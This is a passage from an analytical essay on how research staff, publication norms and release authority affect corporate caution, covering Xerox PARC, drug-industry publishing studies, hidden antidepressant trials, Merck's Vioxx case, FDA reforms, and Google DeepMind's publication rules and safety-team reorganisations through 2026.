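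The largest departure was over who ran the lab. In 1983 a new director, William Spencer, tried to bring Robert Taylor, the head of the Computer Science Laboratory, under control, and Taylor resigned. Ornstein and some colleagues had expected this and had asked Xerox's president and chairman to intervene. The executives refused, and within a year most of the laboratory's senior members had left, many of them to join Taylor at a rival, Digital Equipment Corporation. These researchers were among the most employable computer scientists in the world, but even their threat to leave did not change the executives' minds about how the researchers' own laboratory should be managed. They would have had still less power to stop a product they thought was unsafe.

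## Drug companies: publishing scientists and the Vioxx failure

The drug industry is a good place to look for evidence that publishing researchers make a company more careful with its products. A new drug can easily kill someone, and companies in the United States cannot sell one until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Starting in the late 1970s, the large drug companies hired more research scientists and let them publish.

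### From screening to science

Until the late 1970s, companies found most new drugs by screening. They tried thousands of compounds on animals, for example by injecting them into rats with high blood pressure, and kept whatever worked, often without anyone knowing why. Science-driven or "rational" discovery starts instead from the biology of the disease. *The Diffusion of Science-Driven Drug Discovery* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 1999) illustrates the change with depression: a company asks its scientists for something that inhibits the uptake of serotonin, rather than something that makes a rat less depressed. Many people date the change from captopril, a blood pressure drug that Squibb synthesised in 1977.

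The new method needed scientists who could keep up with university biology, and letting them publish helped companies recruit them. Publishing also meant that outside reviewers checked the quality of their work, and university scientists were more likely to treat them as colleagues if their papers were good.

Henderson and Cockburn (1994), in *Measuring Competence?*, used internal data on individual research programmes at ten major firms to study why some companies' research was more productive than others'. One measure, based on interviews, rated how much a scientist's reputation in the wider scientific community counted towards promotion. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, cites their finding that moving from the bottom of this scale to the top was associated with a rise of about 40 percent in research productivity.

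Productivity here means roughly the number of important patents a programme produces relative to its spending. Companies usually apply for a patent years before they know whether a compound is safe in people, so this measure can't show whether a drug is dangerous. The promotion scores also came from a single interviewer, and Cockburn and colleagues later acknowledged that this made them hard to check.

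For their own study, they used public records instead. They matched the names on patents with the names on scientific papers for 16 large companies, which together made about half of US drug sales in 1993. They measured each company by the share of its inventors who published a paper within two years of applying for a patent. At the start of the 1980s, this share ranged from 23 to 76 percent. By the early 1990s, the average was much higher and the companies were closer together, but those that started low had taken more than ten years to catch up.

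The delay is surprising if publishing scientists were so productive. Interviewees at seven companies told Cockburn and colleagues that some firms had a tradition of respecting pure science and some had hired a research head who believed in it. One scientist recalled that his company was "swimming in cash" when basic research was in fashion. A manager at a slower company thought publishing was "just a waste of time". In the statistics, a company's starting position explained most of the differences. Companies that earned more of their sales from heart and circulation drugs, where the new biology first became useful, also had more inventors who published. None of these explanations involves patient safety.

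### Hiring star scientists

*Do Firms Change Capabilities by Hiring New People?* (Lacetera, Cockburn and Henderson, 2004) is a draft study of the scientists drug companies employed. It is the closest of this group to the question of workforce balance, because a company can change its promotion rules without changing its staff. The study identified 36,314 scientists who had published from 21 drug companies between 1980 and 1994. It counted 936 of them as "stars", meaning they averaged more than five papers a year over three years. The companies employed about 320 stars in 1980 and more than 800 by 1992. Of the stars whose previous employer was known, 91 percent came from universities, hospitals and other organisations outside business.

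Lacetera and colleagues then asked whether the stars' new colleagues behaved differently. They excluded the stars' own papers and patents, since hiring prolific authors automatically raises a company's output. When a company hired one standard deviation more stars than usual in one year, the share of its other inventors who published tended to be about four percentage points higher the next year.

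This fits the idea that researchers bring their norms with them and pass them on. But a company that decides to take science seriously may both hire stars and reward publication, so that decision would explain both the hiring and the increase in publishing. Lacetera and colleagues tried several statistical corrections for this. The association mostly held, though less precisely in some versions, and they did not consider the cause settled. Even if the stars did change their colleagues, the change was in how much those colleagues published.

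### What scientists pay for the right to publish

Stern measured how much the right to publish was worth to scientists who care about their reputation outside the firm. If they value this right, a company that lets them publish should be able to pay them less. But the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money, so comparing different people hides the trade-off.

Stern avoided this by comparing job offers made to the same person. In 1998 and 1999, he surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs. Of these, 66 had received more than one suitable offer, for a total of 166 offers. Across the whole sample, offers that allowed publishing paid about 3 percent more, a difference that could easily be chance. Among offers to the same person, those that allowed publishing paid about 25 percent less. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so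 the right to publish cost a typical biologist around $15,000 a year.

The estimate is uncertain. More than 90 percent of the offers allowed publishing, and the salary analysis covered 123 offers, so the comparison depends on perhaps a dozen that did not. When Stern excluded university jobs, the discount shrank and was only marginally significant. He also found that offers with stronger incentives to publish paid less. This supports the same conclusion, and the incentives varied more across offers than permission to publish did.

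Stern's result also casts doubt on the productivity gain of 40 percent. Suppose that companies which encourage publishing pay their scientists 20 percent less, and that salaries make up two thirds of research spending. Then

saving = 0.20 × 2/3 ≈ 13 percent of the budget

scientists for the same money = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.13) ≈ 1.15

The company can employ about 15 percent more scientists of the same quality, which accounts for more than a third of the gain even if no scientist works better. Some of the rest may come from the scientists' ability, because the biologists who received higher salary offers were also somewhat more likely to take jobs that let them publish.

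These studies give good reason to think that hiring researchers and loosening publication norms went together in the drug industry. But they measure patents, papers and pay, and a company could do well on all three while selling a dangerous drug.

### The missing antidepressant trials

The inventors in these studies worked on discovery, which ends when a company has a promising compound. Physicians and statisticians then test the compound on people in clinical trials, and the results determine whether the company can sell it. A company can gain recruits and goodwill by publishing a paper on how a disease works, but it can lose sales by publishing a trial in which its drug did no better than a placebo.

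Companies have to tell the FDA about the trials they intend to use in an application, state the main outcome in advance and submit the results. The agency's files therefore include trials that never appeared in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) checks the published record against those files. Turner, a psychiatrist, had reviewed drugs for the FDA. The team found 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched for a publication matching each trial.

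| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48, or 94 percent, seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that 38 of all 74 trials, or 51 percent, showed this. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. Each drug still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit.

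Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals, whose editors like positive results, had rejected them. But rejection can't explain the 11 trials that were published as successes after the FDA had judged otherwise. The papers often made these trials look successful by emphasising a different outcome from the one the company had named in advance.

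Eli Lilly and Pfizer both made antidepressants in this group, and both were among the 16 companies whose inventors were publishing more and more. So a company could be open about its laboratory science and much less open about its trials. One would expect this if companies allowed publication mainly to attract scientists, because a biologist's reputation depends on discoveries, and few scientists advance their careers by reporting that their employer's drug failed.

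### Trial registration as an outside rule

The remedy came mostly from outside the companies. A 1997 law required a public register of trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, which the government opened in 2000 as ClinicalTrials.gov. Many companies left entries vague or made none. In June 2004, New York's attorney general sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children. The company denied wrongdoing and settled within months, agreeing to post summaries of its trials online.

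That September, the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish a new trial only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling in or after July 2005. It gave researchers and companies the same reason to comply, since neither could publish a late-registered trial in the journals that doctors read.

Registration works a little like Shewhart's control charts at Bell Labs, in which the inspector set the limits before seeing the day's failures. A company that has publicly named its main outcome can't quietly swap it for one with better results, and anyone can see when a registered trial's results are missing. Registration doesn't make anyone publish, but a 2007 law required sponsors of many trials to post their results on the register, usually within a year of the trial's main completion date.

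Reporting seems to have improved. When Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis for four newer antidepressants, about half of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive had been published in line with the FDA's judgment, compared with 3 of 36 in the earlier group. Registration was one change in those years, but companies had also faced lawsuits and a good deal of bad publicity.

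Universities have done worse than companies at reporting trial results under the 2007 law. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent at all. Companies were considerably more likely to comply than universities, hospitals and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. Universities have a higher proportion of researchers than any drug company, but large companies have staff whose whole job is to meet regulators' deadlines.

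### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Vioxx was Merck's brand name for rofecoxib, a painkiller that the FDA approved in May 1999. Older painkillers such as naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 reduces pain and swelling, while blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach and cause dangerous bleeding. Merck's scientists designed Vioxx to block only COX-2.

Blocking only COX-2 could also raise the risk of a heart attack. Platelets, the blood cells that form clots, use COX-1 to make a substance that promotes clotting, while blood vessels rely largely on COX-2 to make another that opposes it. A drug that blocks only COX-2 could therefore reduce the second substance without reducing the first, and a clot in an artery of the heart causes a heart attack. Merck's researchers knew of this possible risk before Vioxx went on sale.

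Merck's VIGOR trial tested whether Vioxx was easier on the stomach than naproxen. It gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis one of the two drugs for about nine months, with Vioxx at twice the usual long-term dose. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen in Patients with Rheumatoid Arthritis* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, 2000) reported that Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach and gut problems, but that 0.4 percent of the Vioxx group had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 percent of the naproxen group.

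The percentages correspond to 17 people in the Vioxx group and 4 in the comparison group. Three more people in the Vioxx group had heart attacks before the trial ended, but the paper left them out. Including them brings the total to 20, or 0.5 percent. In December 2005 the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, issued an "expression of concern". Its editors wrote that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks months before publication, in time to correct the paper.

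Edward Scolnick, the president of Merck's research laboratories, saw the results in March 2000. In a 9 March email to colleagues, later made public through lawsuits, he wrote that the heart problems were "clearly there". He called them "mechanism based as we worried it was", meaning that they came from the way the drug worked. Scolnick was a physician who had made his name in cancer genetics at the National Institutes of Health, and he ran one of the most admired research organisations in the industry.

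Merck kept Vioxx on the market and told doctors that naproxen had probably protected people's hearts. In September 2001, the FDA sent the company a warning letter about a promotional campaign that the agency believed played down the heart attacks. The drug's label did not describe the VIGOR heart results until April 2002. By 2003, Vioxx was earning $2.5 billion a year.

APPROVe, the trial that ended Vioxx sales, tested whether the drug could prevent growths in the bowel. It compared Vioxx with placebo in 2,586 people. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported that 46 people taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 taking placebo. The trial's outside safety board recommended stopping it early. Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004, about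 a week after hearing from the board.

### Merck's defence

Merck had a reasonable scientific argument in 2000. VIGOR had no placebo group, because leaving people with rheumatoid arthritis untreated for months would have been hard to justify. The difference in heart attacks between the two groups could therefore mean that Vioxx caused them or that naproxen prevented them. Naproxen makes platelets less sticky, as aspirin does, so the second explanation was plausible. Merck also said that its earlier placebo-controlled trials, including some in people with Alzheimer's disease, had shown no excess of heart attacks. Scolnick later said he changed his mind after looking at this evidence.

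The size of the gap counted against this explanation. If naproxen accounted for all of it, and the naproxen group would otherwise have had about 20 heart attacks like the Vioxx group, then it must have prevented 16 of them:

16 ÷ 20 = 80 percent

Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevents well under half of them. But one group had only 4 heart attacks, so chance could have greatly exaggerated the gap, and the result could have reflected a mixture of some protection, some harm and some luck. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of Cardiovascular Events and Rofecoxib*, combined the trials in date order and argued that the danger had been clear by the end of 2000. Merck disputed their choice of trials.

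Merck also disclosed more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. It announced the difference in heart attacks in March 2000, within weeks of learning of it, and gave the FDA the data, including the three cases missing from the paper. Merck said it left those cases out because they happened after the date it had set in advance for counting heart problems. It had set a later date for stomach problems, which is one reason the explanation did not satisfy the editors. The FDA did not order the withdrawal, and in February 2005 its outside advisers voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market with restrictions, but Merck did not bring it back. In 2007, the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

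Merck's belief about naproxen may have been sincere, but the company could have tested it. It did not quickly run a large trial designed to measure heart risk, and the decisive evidence came four years later from a study of bowel growths. Such a trial would have been expensive and might have ended sales of a very profitable drug while a rival, Celebrex, was competing for the same patients. Merck would have faced those pressures whatever its mix of staff.

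Scolnick's email counts against the idea that researchers make a company cautious. He was Merck's most senior researcher, and he noticed the hazard almost at once, understood how it might arise and had the standing to insist on an answer, but he ended up defending the drug. Merck's chief executive at the time, Raymond Gilmartin, had trained as an electrical engineer, but the emails that became public do not show him overruling a worried scientist.

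### Guest authors

Outside researchers helped Merck make its case, sometimes without doing much of the research. Ross, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib*, examined company documents from the lawsuits. They found cases where Merck's staff, or writers it had hired, prepared a paper and then recruited a university scientist as an author, often the first one listed. Of 24 papers on clinical trials, 22 disclosed that Merck had paid for the work. Only 36 of 72 review articles, which summarise other people's research, disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or payments to the author.

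Ross and colleagues disclosed that they had worked as paid consultants to people suing Merck. Merck replied that its scientists had done much of the research and that the outside authors had made real contributions. The documents can't always show how much a professor contributed by phone. But Jeffrey Lisse, the first author of another Vioxx trial, told the *New York Times* in 2005 that Merck had designed and run the trial, written the first draft, and then sent it to him to edit.

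Some of these scientists were careless about what they signed, even though they cared about their reputations, because an extra paper in a good journal helped their careers and readers could not tell who had written it. A professor's name was valuable to Merck because doctors thought of professors as independent.

### The two offices at the FDA

The FDA had its own problem with how it divided authority between two offices. The Office of New Drugs reviewed applications and decided whether a drug could go on sale. A separate, much smaller office watched for harm afterwards. It was called the Office of Drug Safety for much of the Vioxx period, and later the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology. If its staff thought a drug needed a stronger warning, they could only advise, and the Office of New Drugs, which had approved the drug, decided.

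David Graham, an epidemiologist in the safety office, told a Senate committee about this in November 2004. He had led a study of 1.4 million members of the Kaiser Permanente health plan. It found that people on high doses of Vioxx were more than three times as likely to develop serious heart disease as people who had not recently taken such painkillers. Graham testified that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. The agency's leaders replied that they had only questioned his methods, as scientific reviewers should.

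At the FDA's request, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, examined the country's drug safety system. Its report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), found that the two offices had unequal authority, formal roles and resources. It recommended that they share authority over decisions about drugs already on sale, and that someone from the safety office join the team reviewing each new drug. The report also criticised the FDA's dependence on fees from drug companies. The fees came with deadlines for reviewing applications, and for years the FDA could spend very little of the money on monitoring drugs after approval.

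Both offices employed physicians and scientists, so a difference between professions can't explain much of this imbalance. The staff who noticed harm after approval lacked the power to act on it, and those with the power had to reconsider their own earlier decision. This is some of the clearest evidence so far that release authority matters, though it comes from a regulator, which earns nothing from a drug's sales.

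The FDA also had little power over companies once a drug was on sale. It could threaten to withdraw approval, a slow and drastic step, but otherwise it had to negotiate. The talks over the Vioxx label lasted more than a year after the agency's advisers had recommended adding the heart results. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007 changed this in several ways:

- The FDA could order a company to change a label when new safety information emerged.
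- It could require further studies or trials after approval, and fine companies that did not do them.
- It could make approval depend on a plan to limit risks, such as special training for doctors who prescribe the drug.
- It had to build a system that searches the medical records and insurance claims of millions of people for signs of harm.

The same law introduced the requirement to post trial results. It did not create the independent safety centre that some senators had proposed, and it left both offices where they were. In 2009, the FDA agreed internally that the two offices would have an equal voice in important safety decisions. Officials could have done that without hiring anyone or passing a law.

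### Scientists in senior management

Vioxx is one case, and a better test would compare many drug companies, perhaps by checking whether those with scientists as chief executives or directors have fewer dangerous products or recall them sooner. There seems to be no good study of this, so there is very little evidence that scientists at the top make drug companies safer.

The closest result comes from Cockburn, Henderson and Stern's *Untangling the Origins of Competitive Advantage* (2000), which returned to their 16 companies and recorded whether each chief executive had a scientific background. The researchers expected companies led by scientists to adopt the new research methods faster, but found no significant link between the chief executive's background and the share of inventors who published. They suggested that their measure of background may have been too crude, and it does treat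 a chief executive who once studied chemistry the same as one who spent 20 years in a laboratory. With so few companies, the analysis could also have missed a modest effect.

Researchers have linked other features of company leadership to recalls. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found more recalls at FDA-regulated companies whose chief executives received more of their pay in stock options, which gain value if the share price rises but cost the holder nothing if it falls. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined 4,271 recalls by 92 medical product companies. Companies with women on their boards recalled the most dangerous products about four weeks sooner.

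Someone could repeat either study using directors' scientific training instead of their pay or sex. The results would need careful reading, because a company that announces many recalls may be making worse products or may be quicker to admit problems with them.

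## Google: from open research to product-led publication rules

Google's researchers published AI work for years before the company sold a chatbot, so its history shows how a lab's publication norms changed once the research became a product. In the 2010s Google had two AI labs. Google Brain, started in 2011, worked alongside the product teams in California. DeepMind, a London company Google bought in 2014, was much more independent. By August 2026 Google had merged the two labs, restricted what their staff could publish, and put the combined lab under the executive responsible for Gemini, Google's main AI model. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, which may also explain most of these changes.

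### Publishing the transformer

Google was publishing its technical work before it had AI labs. In 2004 two of its engineers, Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, published a description of the software Google used to split huge calculations across thousands of computers, and outsiders soon wrote a free version. Both men held doctorates, but their job was to build systems, so the habit of publishing did not come only from researchers.

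The best-known example is the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, by eight people who nearly all worked at Google. Most translation programs then read a sentence one word at a time. The paper introduced the transformer, a design that compares every word with every other word and calculates how much each one matters to the meaning of the rest. Many chips can make these comparisons at the same time, so developers could train much larger models. Google also released the code, and OpenAI later built ChatGPT on the same design.

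Google had applied for a patent shortly before the paper appeared, much as Bell's lawyers did with the transistor, but it doesn't seem to have used the patent against rivals. It had little reason to, because it made its money from advertising, and a competitor with a better translation program didn't much threaten that business. Openness also helped with hiring. Many scientists joined Google on the promise that they could keep taking part in the wider discussion in their field, according to a May 2023 Washington Post article, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*.

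DeepMind's staff were just as keen to publish, and their work regularly appeared in *Nature*. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* (2021) reported that Google covered the lab's large losses but wanted some revenue in return. The lab's leaders had less authority than their fame suggested. According to TIME, they had hoped an independent ethics board would govern how their technology was used. The board met once, and Google soon replaced it with a company-wide policy called the AI Principles.

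### Why Google held back its early chatbots

Google's researchers described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. They wrote that they were not releasing a public demonstration because they still had to deal with safety and bias. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of Meena's developers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a release, and that executives had refused, saying the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer, who was one of the transformer's inventors, left in 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

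This is better evidence of deployment caution than anything from Xerox, because people at Google gave possible harm as a reason at the time. Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research executive, gave it again in an interview four weeks before ChatGPT came out, saying that Google would not let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" at that stage because that would not be responsible (Fortune, 2023).

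Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Dean, by then the head of Google's AI research, reportedly told staff that a mistake would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. His concern proved reasonable in February 2023, when a promotional video for Google's chatbot, Bard, included a wrong answer about a space telescope and the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by about $100 billion in a day. A chatbot that answered people's questions might also lead them to use Google's search engine less, and advertising on it brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue. It is hard to tell how much each motive counted, but two of the people who had built Google's earlier chatbot wanted to release it and executives stopped them, as at PARC.

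### The Ethical AI dispute

Concern for reputation also affected research into harm. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. They argued that training large language models, which chatbots use, consumed a great deal of energy, that the models absorbed prejudice from text collections too large for anyone to check, and that readers could mistake fluent writing for understanding. Google was already using a language model in its search engine.

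Managers told the Google authors to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and why they objected, and said that if she didn't get answers, she would arrange a date to leave. On 2 December 2020, Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. Gebru says the company fired her. Dean wrote to staff that the authors had given internal reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased.

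Colleagues disputed this account of the rules. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had checked his own papers for sensitive information but never for gaps in the literature. Almost 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company, and the paper appeared the next month.

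Dean may have sincerely thought the paper was weak, but managers could have asked for additions or left the judgment to the conference's reviewers, who accepted it. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had also introduced an extra review for papers on sensitive topics, and that managers had asked authors in at least three cases not to present Google's technology in a negative light.

Researchers elsewhere in the company could still publish on the subject. A year later, DeepMind researchers published a similar list of dangers, including bias, misinformation and environmental costs. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a profile of the ethicist whose team wrote the list, reports no comparable dispute. DeepMind did not run a search engine, and it had its own managers, who had seen how badly the first dispute went.

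### ChatGPT, Bard and the merger

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following February, Dean told his staff to stop sharing their work until Google had turned it into products. He had run the department like a university, and its researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, according to the Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. Some researchers left because of the new restrictions.

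Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that the company had lowered the scores it required of experimental AI products on some tests. It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led a team reviewing AI risks, had overruled team members who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that senior people from research, product and business had jointly approved a limited launch. Other employees thought Google had been careful, and two of its responsible-AI teams had drawn up about 20 policy priorities for Bard.

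Less than five months passed between Ghahramani's interview and Bard's release. The balance of researchers and engineers can't have changed much in that time, so it is a poor explanation for such a large change in caution. In those months, however, millions of people had started using a competitor's chatbot.

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Two years earlier, DeepMind's leaders had sought more autonomy and failed to get it. After the merger, the lab's researchers still worked on two continents, which slowed decisions and annoyed people on both, according to *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Bloomberg Businessweek spoke to about two dozen employees for a June 2024 article on the lab's turn from research to products,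 and many were frustrated, according to PYMNTS's summary, *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

Formally, though, researchers had gained authority over products. Hassabis has a doctorate in neuroscience and later shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After Gemini produced historically absurd pictures of people in early 2024, he demanded more control and got it, according to *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026). In October 2024, Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into his lab.

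The lab also took over more of the safety review. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a WIRED article from early 2024, reports that Google divided the group that had checked its projects against the AI Principles. A council inside Google DeepMind reviewed the most advanced models instead. The reviewers were now closer to the people building the models, but they also worked for the same lab.

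### The 2025 publication rules

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Its reporters spoke to seven current and former scientists at the lab, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers had to wait six months before releasing "strategic" papers on generative AI, and they often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

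Former staff said DeepMind was reluctant to release anything that could help competitors or make Gemini look worse than rival models (*Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). One employee told the Financial Times that the lab had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile.

Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing AI research and that the new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Someone close to the lab said it did not block papers on security flaws, but gave the company concerned time to fix the flaws first. The same person said the changes were partly meant to help researchers, because some had spent months on papers that the lab then refused to approve.

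Google reportedly sorted papers by their strategic value and discouraged unflattering comparisons, so its rules look mainly like secrecy for competitive advantage rather than an effort to prevent misuse. A company withholding research for safety would sort papers by how dangerous they were. It would have no reason to release every paper after six months, since a method for making a weapon would still be dangerous then. It would also favour publishing a model's weaknesses once someone had fixed them, so that users knew what to watch for.

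Safety could have been a reason to hold back the ChatGPT paper, since publishing a flaw can help attackers, but the reported objection was about appearances. Commercial and safety motives can also lead to the same decision. If a paper would help a rival build a more capable model sooner, holding it back for six months might give everyone a little more time to prepare.

Google DeepMind continued to publish safety research. The day after the Financial Times report, it released a long paper on building highly capable AI safely, written on the assumption that such systems could exist by 2030. The company therefore resembled the drug companies, which published their laboratory science freely but were much less willing to publish trials in which their products did badly.

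Both safety and commercial concerns shaped the release of AlphaFold 3. DeepMind had published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021, but when AlphaFold 3 appeared in *Nature* in May 2024, the lab offered scientists a limited website instead of the code. Google DeepMind had consulted experts on biological risks, and Pushmeet Kohli, its head of AI for science, told *Nature* that the lab also had to protect Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that designs drugs. More than 1,000 scientists objected in an open letter. Google DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use, which protected Isomorphic's business but would not stop someone who wanted to make a toxin.

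The reputation route predicts that companies will loosen their publication rules when researchers are hard to recruit. Google tightened its rules while competitors were offering AI researchers enormous sums, so something must have outweighed the pressure to loosen them. One possibility is money. The biologists in Stern's survey accepted lower pay in return for the right to publish, and a rich company can offer higher pay in return for less freedom to publish. Researchers who wanted to work on the most advanced models also had few open labs to move to, because OpenAI and other rivals were publishing less too.

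### The Gemini 2.5 Pro documentation

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, a document that describes how a developer built and tested a model. The company said that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat competing models by "meaningful margins". Three weeks later, Google published a six-page model card, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". It published a longer report in late June.

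At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside organisations had helped test them. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking that promise. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that they also objected to its refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested one of its models.

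Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. If so, the failure was in reporting and not necessarily in testing. But for the first three weeks outsiders could not judge the tests, and they could judge little from the six pages that followed.

Google and the lawmakers disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a preview and promised the full report for the final one. The lawmakers wanted the duty to report to begin as soon as the public could use a model, because a preview can also hurt someone. Drug companies can't make Google's argument as easily, because they must submit their results to the FDA before they sell a drug.

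Competition probably encouraged Google's haste. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not one of its most advanced.

Google documented its next major model, Gemini 3, better in November 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), Google published a report on severe risks with the launch and gave the UK institute early access to the model. It also named several of the independent testers, which the lawmakers had asked for. Their letter may have helped, but Google was already revising its safety framework. Google made these improvements while still competing hard, so competition does not make thin documentation inevitable.

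### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. He reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but does not have the title of chief executive himself (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Dean left the same day to start a company with Ghemawat and two other colleagues. He told the New York Times that people outside a public company could make choices that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

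Kavukcuoglu founded DeepMind's deep learning team and led some of its best-known research, so his background is close to that of the people he now manages. Yann LeCun, who supervised his doctorate, also called him "a great engineer". Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis differ more clearly in their responsibilities than as engineer and researcher. Hassabis will concentrate on science and long-term strategy, while Kavukcuoglu has to deliver Gemini.

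Accounts differ on how sudden the change was. Hassabis had reportedly been handing over Gemini for about a year. Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to California and that the lab was losing some of its independence (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). A Google spokesperson denied the shift to California and said the lab would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

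By then, Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed launch dates in June and July. The engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding, and nobody in their account mentioned a danger, so the delays, like the Alto's, are not evidence of caution. In April, Google co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of the lab's employees to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026).

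A week before the reorganisation, the Financial Times reported that most of the original AlphaFold authors had changed jobs within the past year. Some now worked on Gemini and others on enzymes, nuclear fusion, genomics or drug design at Isomorphic. Almost a quarter of the authors who had been full-time Google DeepMind staff had left the company (PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*). Kohli said the lab had focused on single scientific problems for nine years, and that "the strategy has evolved" towards systems built on Gemini that could help scientists in many fields.

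Most of these moves would barely change a count of researchers and engineers. Someone who leaves AlphaFold for Gemini still has the same doctorate and perhaps the same title, but now works on a product with a launch date and competitors. If people notice the hazards of the work they are currently doing, their assignment could matter more than their training. The move could also be good for safety, since Gemini has far more users than AlphaFold and would benefit from careful scientists.

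### Where the safety staff work

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving its AI responsibility team, about 90 people, out of Google DeepMind. From early September the team would belong to Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Its members test whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and study the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Some members told managers that the team would be less independent and would see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

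Helen King, who leads the team, said it would keep its access to the lab, its computing resources and its staff numbers, and would continue to publish. Google said bringing its responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products. Darth Sahara (2026) reports both statements in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*.

A team outside the lab might criticise Gemini more easily, because its managers would not answer to the person responsible for launching the model. But people in a lobbying division have their own reasons to dislike bad news. The change may also be smaller than it sounds, because Google DeepMind's safety governance staff already worked under its vice president for global affairs, Tom Lue, a lawyer, according to Stanford's *Tom Lue*.

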